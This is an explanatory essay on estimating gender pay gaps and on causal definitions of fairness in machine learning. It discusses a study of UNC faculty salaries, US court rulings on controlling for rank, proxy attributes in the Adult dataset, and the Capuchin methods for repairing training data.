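*Evaluating Gender Wage Inequality in Academia using Causal Inference Methods* (Zhang and Hannig, 2026) uses a much larger dataset than Salaries. It covers the 2022 salaries of 12,039 tenure-track faculty at all sixteen campuses of the University of North Carolina system. The records don't include gender, so Zhang and Hannig inferred it from first names with an online service and checked the doubtful cases by hand. They measured research output by Google Scholar's count of publications with at least ten citations. They could find this count for 4,982 of the faculty (41%), and their main results come from that group.

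The study controls for rank, years of service, type of university, field (in six broad groups), and research output. It uses ordinary regression and several causal methods, most of which start from a propensity score, here the estimated probability that a person with given values of the controls is a woman. Matching pairs each woman with a man whose score is nearly the same and compares their salaries. Weighting keeps everyone but gives more weight to people whose values of the controls are unusual for their sex. A causal forest uses thousands of decision trees to sort the faculty into groups of similar people and estimates the gap within those groups.

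| Women's pay relative to men's | Faculty with Google Scholar data | All 12,039 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | −11.7% | −12.8% |
| Ordinary regression | −7.1% | −8.8% |
| Matching | −6.6% | −6.0% |

In the smaller group, the estimated gap is 6.2% with weighting and 6.0% with the causal forest. The forest estimates range from about 5.5% in the natural and social sciences to about 7% in medical and health sciences. Medical and health sciences would include both nursing and surgery, so part of the 7% reflects specialty if women more often work in the lower-paid specialties.

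The close agreement between the methods offers limited reassurance because they all hold the same attributes fixed, including rank. Zhang and Hannig treat rank as a confounder. Their causal graph has an arrow from the controls to gender because, they argue, hiring, promotion and retention shape which positions women hold. But promotion doesn't change a person's gender, so if promotion depends on gender, the arrow runs from gender to rank, and rank is a mediator. The 6 to 7% is then the gap among faculty of equal rank, field, service and research output, and gender's total effect on pay could be considerably larger.

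The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the pay gap comes through rank. In the full data, women are about 14 percentage points less likely than men to be full professors. Full professors earn about 50% more than assistant professors with the other controls held fixed. By Gelbach's method, the difference in rank lowers women's pay relative to men's by 5 to 6%, about as much as the gap that remains after matching. Some of this effect is not due to bias, since the women have roughly three fewer years of service, but the data can't show how much comes from biased promotion.

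The study has other weaknesses. The regression that follows the matching includes rank only multiplied by years of service, so it treats a full professor who arrived that year like a newly hired assistant professor. The ordinary regression has a separate term for each rank, which avoids this problem, and it gives larger gaps. The raw figures compare average dollars, while the adjusted ones compare logarithms of salary, so part of the fall from 11.7% to about 6% may come from the change of scale. The faculty with Google Scholar data are also a selected group, with 39% women compared with 46% overall. Even so, a gap of this size among people of equal rank is hard to dismiss as chance in a sample this large, whereas the gap in the Salaries data could easily be chance.

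### How US courts have treated rank

Since the 1970s, American courts have had to decide which controls are legitimate, mostly under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal law against employment discrimination. Chassonnery-Zaïgouche (2020), in *How economists entered the 'numbers game'*, examines the question in 26 cases. In one, a valve manufacturer in Alabama defended its lower pay for Black workers with a regression that controlled for skill level and merit ratings. The court rejected both controls because the skill measure was based on job classes the company had assigned, and white supervisors had rated merit without written standards.

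In a later case against a telephone company, the judge refused to accept salary class as a control, because productivity was supposed to explain salary class. In 1980 the lawyer Michael Finkelstein discussed such controls in the *Columbia Law Review*. He called them "tainted" variables because they were supposed to measure productivity, but discrimination may have affected them too.

The question was hardest in faculty cases, because universities do reward good work with promotion. In *Sobel v. Yeshiva University* (1988), decided by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, women doctors on the faculty of Yeshiva's medical school said that it paid them less than men. The university wanted rank in the regression because rank reflects research and clinical work that a count of publications misses. Without rank, real differences in productivity could look like discrimination.

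The women replied that rank was not an independent influence on salary, since the same factors determined both. The university had defended using rank on the grounds that promotion depends on intangible judgements of merit, but the women argued that sex discrimination can enter through those judgements. They wanted rank in the regression only if there was clear evidence that the university had consistently applied neutral and objective standards. The trial judge accepted the use of rank, finding that the university had promoted people on merit.

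While the women's appeal was pending, the Supreme Court decided *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), which concerned the pay of Black employees in North Carolina's agricultural extension service. The employees' regression included race, education, job title and length of employment. An appeals court had refused to accept it as proof because it left out other influences, such as differences in pay rises between counties. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that missing variables normally affect how much a regression proves, but not whether a court may consider it. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Supreme Court Again Strikes Down a Regression Model*, the justices added in a footnote that some regressions are too incomplete to be admitted, a caveat that most courts largely ignored.

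*Bazemore* allows employees to present a regression that omits rank and argue about how much weight it deserves, though it didn't decide whether rank is a proper control. It also held that an employer breaks the law by continuing to pay salaries that reflect discrimination from before Title VII applied. This was relevant to the Yeshiva women's claim that roughly equal percentage rises had preserved low starting salaries from before 1972, as in the example of the 3% rises. The Second Circuit ordered a new trial so that a court could consider that claim properly.

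A year later, the Second Circuit decided *Ottaviani v. State University of New York at New Paltz* (1989), in which the salary dispute depended partly on whether to control for rank. Women on the faculty alleged discrimination in initial rank, promotion and salary between 1973 and 1984. Their statistician, Mary Gray, predicted women's salaries from publications, doctorates and experience, leaving out rank because she considered it tainted. She found that women earned $1,036 to $2,277 less than predicted, depending on the year. The trial judge found that the women had failed to prove discrimination in rank, so she treated rank as a legitimate influence on pay and considered Gray's main study fundamentally flawed. Other regressions that included rank persuaded the judge only in part, and the women lost. The appeals court upheld the result, but it reviewed the judge's findings only for clear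 error.

According to the National Academies' guide, the university in this case showed that there was no discrimination in rank, but the Second Circuit wrote in its ruling that the women had "failed to prove" it. Campbell's equivalence test is based on this distinction. A court has to decide who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, but a statistician doesn't have to assume that rank is free of discrimination just because nobody has proved otherwise.

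Other courts have decided the question on the facts of each case. In *Coser v. Moore* (1984), a case about faculty at Stony Brook in New York, the trial judge found that prior academic rank was related to the job. The National Academies also cite a 2018 case against Microsoft, in which a court approved an expert's decision to leave out two variables that gender bias might have tainted. Seniority can raise the same problem, and in a 1991 case a court allowed a limited amount of it to be treated as the result of past discrimination. These decisions are compatible because whether an attribute is tainted can depend on the employer.

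In *Sobel*, the Second Circuit also required an employer who complains about a missing variable to show that including it would weaken the evidence of a gap. *The Use and Misuse of Econometric Evidence in Employment Discrimination Cases* (Hersch and Bullock, 2014) argues that courts often don't require this. In 78 published cases, employees were much less likely to win when the court accepted one of three common criticisms of a regression: missing variables, a small sample or a lack of statistical significance. This doesn't prove that the criticisms were wrong, because courts may accept them more often when the case is weak. But the missing-variable criticism is valid only when men and women differ in the missing attribute.

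### Measuring pay and promotion separately

An analyst can estimate the pay gap with and without controlling for rank, and study promotion as a separate outcome, so that the result does not depend entirely on one view of rank.

1. **Estimate the gap without rank.** Use controls that the employer did not decide, such as degree, field and experience before hiring. Report the gap with its confidence interval.
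2. **Add rank and estimate the gap again.** Give each rank its own term in the regression. The change in the gap is the part that goes with rank, whether promotion was fair or not.
3. **Test starting rank and promotion.** For starting rank, compare men and women with similar records when the employer hired them. For promotion, begin with everyone who was eligible in a given year, including people who did not apply and people who later left. Compare the promotion rates of men and women with similar records at that time.
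4. **Check years of service.** Repeat the pay estimates with years since the PhD, with years of service, and with both. Then estimate the gap separately for recent and long-serving staff.

If the salary gap is large before controlling for rank and small afterward, and women win fewer promotions than similar men, the differences in rank probably reflect unfair treatment, and the estimate without rank deserves more weight. If promotion rates are nearly equal and the confidence interval for the difference is narrow, the estimate with rank is the better measure of unequal pay. Promotion records can also be biased, for example if a department gives women more committee work, which leaves them less time to publish.

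Small employers often make too few promotion decisions to tell whether a gap in promotion rates is due to chance. If a university promotes 45 of 60 eligible men and 30 of 60 eligible women with similar records, the rates are 75% and 50%, and chance would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time. If a college promotes 9 of 12 men and 6 of 12 women, the rates are the same as the university's, but chance would produce that difference about 20% of the time. The college could get a larger sample by combining several years of decisions. Until then, it should publish both pay estimates, because it can't tell from its records which is closer to the truth.

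## Deciding which attributes may carry a group difference

Deleting the gender column from income or salary records usually doesn't stop a model from using gender, because other columns carry the same information. In the Adult dataset, the relationship column includes the values "husband" and "wife", which *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) describes as near-perfect predictors of sex. Husbands and wives make up 45% of the people in the file, and a model can almost always infer their sex without the gender column.

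*Interventional Fairness* (Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) recounts a Reuters report about a program Amazon developed to score job applicants. Amazon started work on it in 2014, using ten years of its own recruiting data, and by 2015 the team had noticed that the scores favoured men. Engineers edited the program to ignore gender, but a résumé can still reveal an applicant's gender through a line such as "captain of the women's chess team". The engineers couldn't be sure that the program did not discriminate by other means, and Amazon abandoned the project in 2017.

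### Predictions without the gender column

Suppose a lender knows only applicants' marital status and approves anyone with at least a 40% estimated chance of a high income. In the invented table of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, 45% of married people and 5% of unmarried people have high incomes. The lender therefore approves every married applicant and rejects everyone else.

| | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
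| Have a high income | 29.0% | 11.4% | 17.6 points |
| Approved | 60% | 16% | 44 points |
| Approved, among people with a high income | 93% | 63% | 30 points |

The raw gap between men and women was the difference in their marriage rates times the difference in high-income rates between married and single people, or 0.44 × 0.40. With its cut-off, the lender accepts every married applicant, at an estimated 45% chance of a high income, and rejects every single one, at 5%. This replaces the 0.40 with 1 and widens the gap to 44 points. The lender also rejects 42 of the 114 women with high incomes because they are single. Giving it the gender column would change none of these figures, since men and women of the same marital status are equally likely to have a high income.

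Deleting a column can create unfairness where there was none. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, imagine a car insurer in a world where aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. People of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. If the insurer ignores race and charges more for red cars, it will overcharge that group. An insurer that takes race into account can adjust for the group's preference, so that any remaining preference for red indicates aggressive driving.

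In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness* (2023), Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues deleted gender and marital status from the Adult dataset and trained models to predict each person's gender from the other columns. The models were right about 85% of the time. The researchers then removed age, race and every column that clearly correlated with gender, marital status, age or race. Six columns remained, including education, occupation and weekly hours. Accuracy fell to 75%, not far above the 68% that comes from guessing "man" every time. But when shown one man and one woman, the best model still gave the man the higher probability of being male about 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

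They also tested what it takes to change an income prediction. For each person with a predicted low income, software generated 100 altered records that the income model would classify as high. A second model then predicted the gender of each altered record. When the income model was built from many small decision trees, the predicted gender switched more often for women than for men, by 70 percentage points before the further deletions and 69 after. The difference fell from 67 to 40 points with logistic regression but rose from 71 to 92 with a neural network.

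These switches show that the income models rely on attributes that differ between men and women, even after the obvious columns are removed. They don't prove that the models inferred anyone's gender. Long hours and well-paid occupations are more common among men, so changes that make a record look like a high earner's also tend to make it look like a man's.

A gap in the predictions also remains. Cornacchia and colleagues trained seven ordinary models without gender or marital status. Among people who had high incomes, the rates at which these models correctly predicted high income for men and women differed by 2 to 8 percentage points. After the further deletions, the difference was still 2 to 7 points.

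The same difficulty arises with language models that read the records as text. In *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025) gave GPT-4o and three open models records from Adult and ACSIncome without the sex and race columns. They asked each model to estimate the probability of a high income and to guess the person's sex (for Adult) or race (for ACSIncome). A separate correction step then used these answers to reduce group differences. On both datasets, it balanced accuracy and fairness better with the group guesses than without them. Information about the group helps correct a gap, and deleting the column makes that information harder to get.

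Careful prompting is a weak substitute for such a correction. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared eight conventional methods with eight ways of choosing the examples in a prompt for GPT-4o-mini, an older, inexpensive model. Across six tasks, two of them on Adult, the conventional methods scored 48 to 60% better on fairness, depending on the measure, and were also more accurate. Stronger language models did not reverse this result. Earlier studies reported better results from prompting partly because their test sets, unlike real populations, had equal numbers of each group and outcome.

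### Screening other columns for proxies

Many lenders also look for proxies among the remaining columns. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, who works for the lending company Upstart, reports that they often combine human review with loose statistical checks, and that some keep "green and yellow and red lists for variables". Sharma proposes a stricter test. For each column, it finds the value or range that gives the strongest evidence of membership in a group. The measure is the Bayes factor, B, which is how many times as common that value is inside the group as outside it. If the group's share of the population is π, the test flags the column when the group's share among people with that value reaches

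T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

With B set at 19, if a group makes up half the population, the test flags a column when at least 95% of the people with some value in that column belong to the group. For a group that makes up 3% of the population, the threshold is only 37%. A fixed threshold of 95% would hardly ever flag a proxy for a small group.

This test would catch Adult's relationship column, but it could miss marital status in the invented table. There, 60% of men and 16% of women are married, so being married has a Bayes factor of only 3.75 in favour of "man". A lender using B = 19 would keep the column and end up with a 44-point gap. Sharma also cites a US Federal Reserve definition, under which a proxy predicts the outcome only because of its association with the group. Marital status isn't a proxy by that definition either, since it separates high earners from low earners even when only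 men are compared. Both approaches measure how well a column reveals gender, rather than how much of a gap it would carry into the lender's decisions.

Deleting attributes associated with gender has no natural stopping point, even if they are ranked by the strength of that association. *Talking Trees*, a 2025 paper about language models that build decision trees, gives an example from Adult. A language model instructed to make its predictions fair between men and women dropped the relationship column and then marital status. In its written reasoning, it then considered occupation and weekly hours, and finally proposed raising the predictions in branches of the tree that contained mostly women. Each step follows from the one before, but continuing this way would at some point discard information that most people think a lender may use.

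### Admissible attributes and justifiable fairness

Salimi and colleagues ask the user to list the admissible attributes, which are those through which gender may influence the prediction. All other attributes are inadmissible. In their overview of the field, they write that this division expresses social norms and values, so no algorithm can derive it from the data.

Their definition of fairness uses interventions. Write S for gender, O for the model's prediction and K for some set of other attributes. A model is K-fair if, for every possible combination of values k and every prediction o,

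Pr(O = o | do(S = woman), do(K = k)) = Pr(O = o | do(S = man), do(K = k))

In words, if an outside intervention fixed all the attributes in K, also changing gender would not change how often the model gives each prediction. A model is *justifiably fair* if this equation holds for every K that contains all the admissible attributes, whether or not K also contains others. Requiring it to hold for the larger sets prevents a bias against married women from cancelling a bias in favour of single women.

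Salimi and colleagues illustrate the definition with an imaginary college whose two departments choose students by their hobbies, which reveal gender perfectly. A student's choice of department is admissible, but hobbies are not.

| | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Department A | 16 of 20 (80%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Department B | 16 of 80 (20%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| **College** | **32 of 100 (32%)** | **32 of 100 (32%)** |

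The overall rates are equal, so comparing only these would reveal no problem. But if everyone had to apply to department A, it would admit 80% of the men and 20% of the women. The equation fails for K = {department}, so the college is not justifiably fair. Its two biases cancel only because most applicants of each sex choose the department biased against them.

One theorem is that a model is justifiably fair if every directed path from gender to the prediction in the causal graph goes through at least one admissible attribute. The converse also holds under faithfulness, which rules out effects that cancel out by coincidence.

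Analysts rarely know the whole graph, so Salimi and colleagues also give them a condition to test on the training data. Among records that agree on all the admissible attributes, the outcome must be unrelated to gender and to the inadmissible attributes. A model trained on such data is justifiably fair if its inputs include every admissible attribute and its estimates match the frequencies in the data. Its estimates then depend only on the admissible attributes, because gender and the inadmissible attributes add no further information about the outcome.

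A second invented table shows why a model should include every admissible attribute. Again, 60% of men and 16% of women are married. Among married people 80% work long hours, and among unmarried people 30% do. Half of those who work long hours have high incomes, compared with 10% of the others, and nothing else affects income. If hours are admissible, the data pass the test, because among people with the same hours, income is unrelated to gender or marriage. But if the analyst trains a model without the hours column, it will use marital status, an inadmissible attribute, as a proxy for hours. It will estimate a 42% chance of a high income for married people and 22% for unmarried people. With the hours column included, marital status would not have affected the estimates.

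Data can also fail the test when the process is fair. In the paper's second college, admission depends only on qualifications, and half the applicants of each sex are qualified. Department A admits all 10 of its male applicants and 40 of its 50 female applicants, while department B admits 40 of 90 men and 10 of 50 women. Both departments seem to favour men, but in each one a larger share of the male applicants are qualified. Department is a collider here, because gender and qualifications both affect which one people choose. The data would pass if the college recorded qualifications and the user listed them as admissible. So although passing the test is enough for justifiable fairness, failing it is only a reason to look more closely.

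### Resolving variables and proxy discrimination

Kilbertus and colleagues assume the causal graph is known and propose two rules with opposite defaults. The stricter rule counts every path from gender to the prediction as "unresolved discrimination" unless it passes through a "resolving variable", an attribute that gender influences in a way the analyst accepts. The condition in Salimi and colleagues' theorem is nearly the same. An analyst could list education as a resolving variable, but a path that runs only through marital status would still count as unresolved discrimination unless the analyst listed marital status too.

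The more permissive rule accepts every path unless it goes through an attribute that the analyst has labelled a proxy. Changing the proxy by an outside intervention must then leave the predictions unchanged:

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

where R is the prediction, and p and p′ are any two values of the proxy P. If marital status is the proxy, deleting its column may not be enough. Suppose marriage adds four hours to a person's working week, and a model predicts income from weekly hours X. Writing P = 1 for married people and 0 for everyone else, a linear model that meets the condition is

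R = λ × (X − 4P)

where λ is the weight on hours. The model deducts four hours from each married person's week, so a married person who works 44 hours gets the same score as an unmarried person who works 40. To do this, it needs the very column that a cautious lender would have deleted. Any influence that gender has on hours by other routes remains, and so does its influence through education.

Neither rule determines which attributes should get which label. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), which includes a later account of this work, describes the labelling as a matter of "deliberate judgment calls". Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that even when the analyst has named the resolving variables, no test on the data alone can always detect unresolved discrimination, because different graphs can produce the same data. Salimi and colleagues' test is consistent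 with this result because it can confirm that a model is fair but can't show that one is unfair.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues apply a stricter standard to each individual. A prediction is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to the other group. For a woman with attributes x, this means

P(O_{S←man}(U) = o | X = x, S = woman) = P(O_{S←woman}(U) = o | X = x, S = woman)

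Here U stands for unrecorded background factors, such as talent or family circumstances, and S←man means setting her gender to "man" in the causal model. The analyst first uses her record to infer her probable background factors, then changes her gender in the model, and finally recalculates everything that gender influences, including her schooling, marital status and hours.

The easiest way to satisfy the definition is to use only attributes that gender doesn't influence. In the usual graph for Adult, these are age and nationality. A model may also use the background factors, if the analyst can estimate them. Suppose women average 36 hours of work a week and men 42, and gender causes the whole difference. A woman who works 40 hours is four hours above her group's average, and a man who works 44 is two hours above his. A model that uses only these deviations would rank her above him.

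The same adjustment could count against women when applied to education, because women now have more education than men among full-time workers in the United States. If gender causes that difference, a counterfactually fair model has to remove it, which many people who want fairer pay for women would not want.

| Rule | What the analyst must supply | Marital status | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
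| Justifiable fairness | A list of admissible attributes | Barred unless listed, but may act through a listed attribute | Allowed if listed |
| No unresolved discrimination | A causal graph and a list of resolving variables | Barred unless listed, but may act through a listed attribute | Allowed if listed |
| No proxy discrimination | A causal graph, its equations and a list of proxies | If listed, its whole influence must cancel, including through hours | Allowed unless listed |
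| Counterfactual fairness | A full causal model with background factors | Only the part that gender did not cause | Only the part that gender did not cause |

Counterfactual fairness requires the most knowledge. Salimi and colleagues object that data can't reveal what would have happened to a particular person, so the result depends heavily on the assumed equations. Path-specific fairness places fewer limits on what a model may use, because it bars gender's influence only along chosen paths. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) explains that the two are the same when the analyst bars all paths.

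### The choice made for Adult

In the extended version of *Capuchin*, Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) treated marital status in the Adult dataset as inadmissible and weekly hours, occupation, education and age as admissible. They assumed that gender's influence through the admissible attributes was fair, noting that other researchers commonly do the same.

There is a good case for this division. Hours and occupation describe the work that produces a person's income, and education often determines what work someone can do, but marriage doesn't qualify anyone for a job. The best evidence suggests married men's higher pay mostly reflects which men marry, so a model that rewards marriage penalises single people for something that probably doesn't affect their work. Marital status is an especially poor input in Adult, where it predicts the label partly because the label combines spouses'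 incomes.

The main objection is that gender also affects hours and occupation, for example when mothers cut their hours after a first birth. If a lender with a 40% cut-off used the second invented table and knew everyone's hours, it would approve the people who work long hours, who are 60% of the men and 38% of the women. This 22-point gap would be acceptable under justifiable fairness, although it comes entirely from the difference in marriage rates, because marital status still affects approval through hours even though the user has barred it.

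Silvia Chiappa's *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) removes the direct effect of sex on income in the Adult dataset and every effect that passes first through marital status, including those that continue through education, occupation or hours. Nabi and Shpitser block the same paths. If marital status is barred because its influence is unfair, removing all these effects is more consistent than letting it act through hours. But this approach requires a full causal graph, and it may not be possible to separate the effects of different paths using the data. Salimi and colleagues therefore consider such methods impractical.

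Treating hours and occupation as inadmissible would avoid the need to separate paths, but a lender who can't see hours or occupation can't distinguish a woman who works full time as an engineer from one who works ten hours a week in a shop. Women whose work is least typical for women would lose the most.

A better reply to the objection is that the right list depends on who uses the model and for what. A bank deciding whether someone can repay a loan didn't choose that person's occupation and has a legitimate reason to ask about it. An employer checking its own pay for bias helped decide who got which job, so it can't simply accept occupation as a justification for a pay gap. The same applies to a university and rank if its promotions may be biased. The choice for Adult is therefore reasonable for a model that predicts income, but it provides little evidence about whether the labour market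 treats women fairly. An analyst can show how much the choice affects the gap by reporting it both with and without occupation and hours as admissible attributes.

People who agree on which attributes may carry a group difference can still disagree about what a fair outcome would be. *Procedural Fairness Through Decoupling Objectionable Data Generating Components* (2023) compares methods that bar the same paths in the Adult income dataset. Chiappa's method, which flips a person's sex for comparison, lowered the share of people with a favourable prediction. For one set of barred links, the paper's alternative leaves sex unchanged and treats everyone as married. Both methods remove the influence of marital status, but an unmarried applicant would much prefer the second.

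### What the law contributes

The law bars some attributes outright and requires a justification for others, but it doesn't supply a complete list. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by sex or marital status, so the invented lender who approves only married people would break the law even if all the applicants were men. The regulation under the act also forbids lenders to discount income because it comes from part-time work. That limits how a lender may use hours, although hours are on the admissible list for Adult. A real lender can avoid much of the problem by asking applicants for proof of their income instead of predicting it.

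Sharma describes two legal theories that apply to such models. *Disparate treatment* means using a protected attribute, or a proxy for it, to make a decision, while *disparate impact* means using a neutral rule that produces unequal outcomes. Some of the causal methods conflict with the disparate treatment theory, because a lender who deducts four hours from married applicants' working weeks treats them differently by marital status, even if the lender is trying to remove its influence.

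Sharma, writing in November 2026, still presents both theories as part of the law that generally governs lending, but the status of disparate impact in federal credit law is now uncertain. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed that its rules under the act no longer recognise disparate impact. A lender has to check whether that change is in force, and what state law requires, before treating a neutral rule with unequal effects as lawful. Neither outcome would allow a lender to refuse a loan because of marital status.

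The list of protected attributes is different in employment law. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026), which tests programs that language models write for the Adult dataset, counts marital status as a protected attribute alongside age, sex, race and region. It cites three American laws and the UK's Equality Act 2010. Only the Equality Act names marriage, and it protects people who are married or in a civil partnership, but not single people. If a developer copies a list of protected attributes from one country or area of law to another, the list can easily be wrong.

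The European Union's Pay Transparency Directive of 2023 requires employers to justify differences in pay by objective, gender-neutral criteria, and it names skills, effort, responsibility and working conditions. Marital status is not on that list. Education can count as evidence of skill if the job needs it. Occupation is harder to defend, because the directive covers work of equal value as well as equal work. Two jobs with different titles, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men, may therefore deserve the same pay, and an analysis that compares people only within the same occupation would miss any pay gap between them.

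Member states had until 7 June 2026 to write the directive into national law, and employers' duties depend on the national version in force. Under the directive, an employer may have to review pay jointly with workers' representatives if a category of workers has a gap in average pay of at least 5% that the employer can't justify by gender-neutral criteria and doesn't correct within six months. The employer then has to defend each criterion, and holding occupation fixed in a statistical model doesn't provide that defence.

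## Repairing the training data

A repair changes the training table so that an ordinary model trained on it no longer passes on the influence the user has ruled out. The modelling software stays the same, and one repaired table can be used to train many models, but the table is no longer a record of what happened to the people in it.

Repairs can differ greatly in how much of the gap they remove. On the invented table of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, one method closes the gap by giving every combination of gender and marital status the same 20.2% share of high incomes. Another changes 440 people's marital status and leaves the whole 17.6-point gap in the labels.

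### Fairness as a rule about the table

Database designers use integrity constraints, which are rules that a table must always satisfy, such as "no two employees share a staff number". Salimi and colleagues propose treating fairness as a rule of this kind. Nobody can remove the arrow from marital status to income in the real world, but an analyst can change the table until it looks as if the arrow were missing. The rule is

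Y ⊥ (S, I) | A

where Y is the label, S is gender, I stands for the inadmissible attributes, A for the admissible ones, and ⊥ means "is independent of". This is the test of training data for justifiable fairness, written as a formula: among records with the same admissible values, the label must be unrelated to gender and the inadmissible attributes.

The second invented table, with weekly hours as the admissible attribute, already satisfies the rule, so a repair would leave it unchanged, including the gap between men (34% with high incomes) and women (25.2%). The first invented table has only gender, marital status and income. If marital status is inadmissible, A is empty, and all four combinations of gender and marital status must have the same share of high incomes. Few real tables are this extreme, but the example shows clearly what each method changes.

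In database research, the repair problem is the task of finding the smallest sufficient change to the data. A repair can delete, insert or edit records, and "smallest" can be defined in several ways.

### The link to multivalued dependencies

Conditional independence is a statement about proportions, and traditional database constraints don't deal with proportions. The closest traditional constraint is the multivalued dependency, which concerns only which records exist. Salimi and colleagues explain it with a table that has three attributes, X, Y and Z, and four records: (a, a, c), (a, b, c), (b, a, c) and (b, b, d). The dependency, written Z ↠ X, requires that among records with the same Z, every value of X that occurs must occur with every value of Y that occurs. In database notation,

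D = Π_XZ(D) ⋈ Π_YZ(D)

This means that splitting the table D into a list of its X–Z pairs and a list of its Y–Z pairs, then joining the two lists wherever Z matches, reproduces the original table.

The example fails this test because (b, b, c) is missing. Both values of X and both values of Y occur with Z = c, so all four combinations should too. Inserting the missing record repairs the table, and so does deleting (b, a, c). If Z were weekly hours, X gender and Y income, the rule would require a woman with a high income among the people working long hours whenever that group includes a woman and a high earner.

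One such woman would be enough, even alongside a thousand men, so the dependency is much weaker than independence. Capuchin, the repair software that Salimi and colleagues built, gets around this by numbering duplicate records. Suppose the four records occur three, two, two and one times. The software adds a column K, in which the three copies of (a, a, c) get the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and then enforces the dependency with K and X treated as a single attribute. The published repair looks like this:

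| Record | Copies before | Copies after |
|---|---|---|
| (a, a, c) | 3 | 2 |
| (a, b, c) | 2 | 2 |
| (b, a, c) | 2 | 1 |
| (b, b, c) | 0 | 1 |
| (b, b, d) | 1 | 1 |

Among the repaired records with Z = c, Y = a in half of those with X = a and half of those with X = b, so X and Y are independent given Z = c.

This repair takes three changes, but two would have been enough. If the software deleted both copies of (a, b, c), every remaining record with Z = c would have Y = a. Y would no longer vary among those records, so neither X nor any other attribute could help predict it. Choosing the repair with the fewest changes is therefore risky, because it may delete the variation needed to train a model.

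Finding the smallest repair is also NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. Salimi and colleagues derive this from a related result about factorizing matrices. The difficulty is easiest to see when the software may only delete records. The records with one value of Z can be arranged in a grid, with the values of X down the side, the values of Y across the top, and a mark wherever a record exists. The repair must keep rows and columns that cross only at marks, while keeping as many marks as possible. With 30 values of X, there are more than a billion sets of rows to consider. Capuchin offers three ways to find a good repair without checking every possibility.

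### Weighted MaxSAT

A MaxSAT solver takes a list of logical conditions, called clauses, and searches for true-or-false values that satisfy them. The values must satisfy every hard clause but may break soft ones. Each broken soft clause adds a penalty, and the solver minimises the total.

Capuchin creates one true-or-false variable for each record that the repaired table might contain. Salimi and colleagues prove that only records made by joining the X–Z and Y–Z lists need to be considered. In the small example without duplicates, these are the four existing records and (b, b, c). The hard clauses have the form

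¬t(x₁, y₁, z) ∨ ¬t(x₂, y₂, z) ∨ t(x₁, y₂, z)

where t is true if the record is in the repaired table, ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". In words, if the table contains (x₁, y₁, z) and (x₂, y₂, z), it must also contain (x₁, y₂, z). The soft clauses ask the solver to keep every original record and to add no new ones, at a cost of 1 for each exception. Inserting (b, b, c) breaks one soft clause, and so does deleting (b, a, c), so the solver may choose either.

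This is the most flexible of Capuchin's methods. The user can forbid insertions, and on the Adult dataset the solver then deleted up to 80% fewer records than a simple procedure that used the same conditions without a solver. The user can also give the solver only a small fraction of the hard clauses, which changes fewer records but satisfies the rule only approximately. The number of clauses grows very quickly when many people share the same admissible values, so the method suits tables with many admissible attributes and small groups.

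MaxSAT is designed to preserve original records, but its clauses do not protect the overall share of high incomes. In the invented table, the smallest repair that equalises the four rates inserts no records and deletes about 320, those of roughly 253 married men and 67 married women with high incomes. About 5% of each group then has a high income. Because the repair removes most of the high earners, a lender's model trained on this table would greatly underestimate what people earn.

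### Rank-one matrix factorization

Capuchin's second method works with counts. For each group of people with the same admissible values, it writes the counts as a matrix M, with a row for each label and a column for each combination of gender and inadmissible values. The invented table has a single group:

| | Married men | Unmarried men | Married women | Unmarried women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 270 | 20 | 72 | 42 |
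| Not high | 330 | 380 | 88 | 798 |

The label is independent of gender and marital status exactly when every column is a multiple of the same column. A matrix with this property has rank one, and it equals a single column U multiplied by a single row V. Capuchin looks for the U and V, with no negative entries, that minimise

‖M − UV‖

which is the square root of the summed squared differences between the old counts and the new ones.

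The best solution for the invented table gives all four combinations a 14.0% share of high incomes. It also changes the size of each group, with married men falling from 600 to about 424, married women falling from 160 to about 113, and unmarried women rising from 840 to about 912. Squaring penalizes large differences heavily, so the large count of 798 unmarried women without high incomes shifts the solution towards that group. The method keeps the counts as close to the originals as possible overall, but it doesn't guarantee that the share of high incomes or the mix of people stays the same.

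### Independent coupling

The third method is a special case of the second that needs no search. Independent coupling calculates the new frequencies P′ directly from the old ones:

P′(y, s, i, a) = P(y, a) × P(s, i, a) / P(a)

Within each group of people with the same admissible values, the repair preserves the exact share of each label and the mix of gender and inadmissible attributes. It removes only the connection between the labels and these attributes, including gender.

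If no attribute in the invented table is admissible, all 2,000 people form one group, and 404 of them (20.2%) have high incomes. Independent coupling then applies that share to everyone.

| Group | People | High income before | High income after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married men | 600 | 270 | 121.2 |
| Unmarried men | 400 | 20 | 80.8 |
| Married women | 160 | 72 | 32.3 |
| Unmarried women | 840 | 42 | 169.7 |
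| **All** | **2,000** | **404** | **404** |

Men and women now have 202 high incomes each. If the analyst reaches these counts by editing labels, about 188 people lose the high-income label and 188 gain it, so nearly a fifth of the records change. The analyst can handle fractional counts by weighting records or by rounding at random.

The MaxSAT repair needed only 320 changes, but independent coupling is the smallest possible repair when measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, another standard measure. This divergence measures how poorly one set of frequencies approximates another, and no table that satisfies the rule approximates the original better. The remaining divergence equals the conditional mutual information between the label and the attributes that the rule separates it from. I think this measure is more sensible for training data than the number of changes, because a model learns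 from how frequently values occur together and doesn't depend on any particular record.

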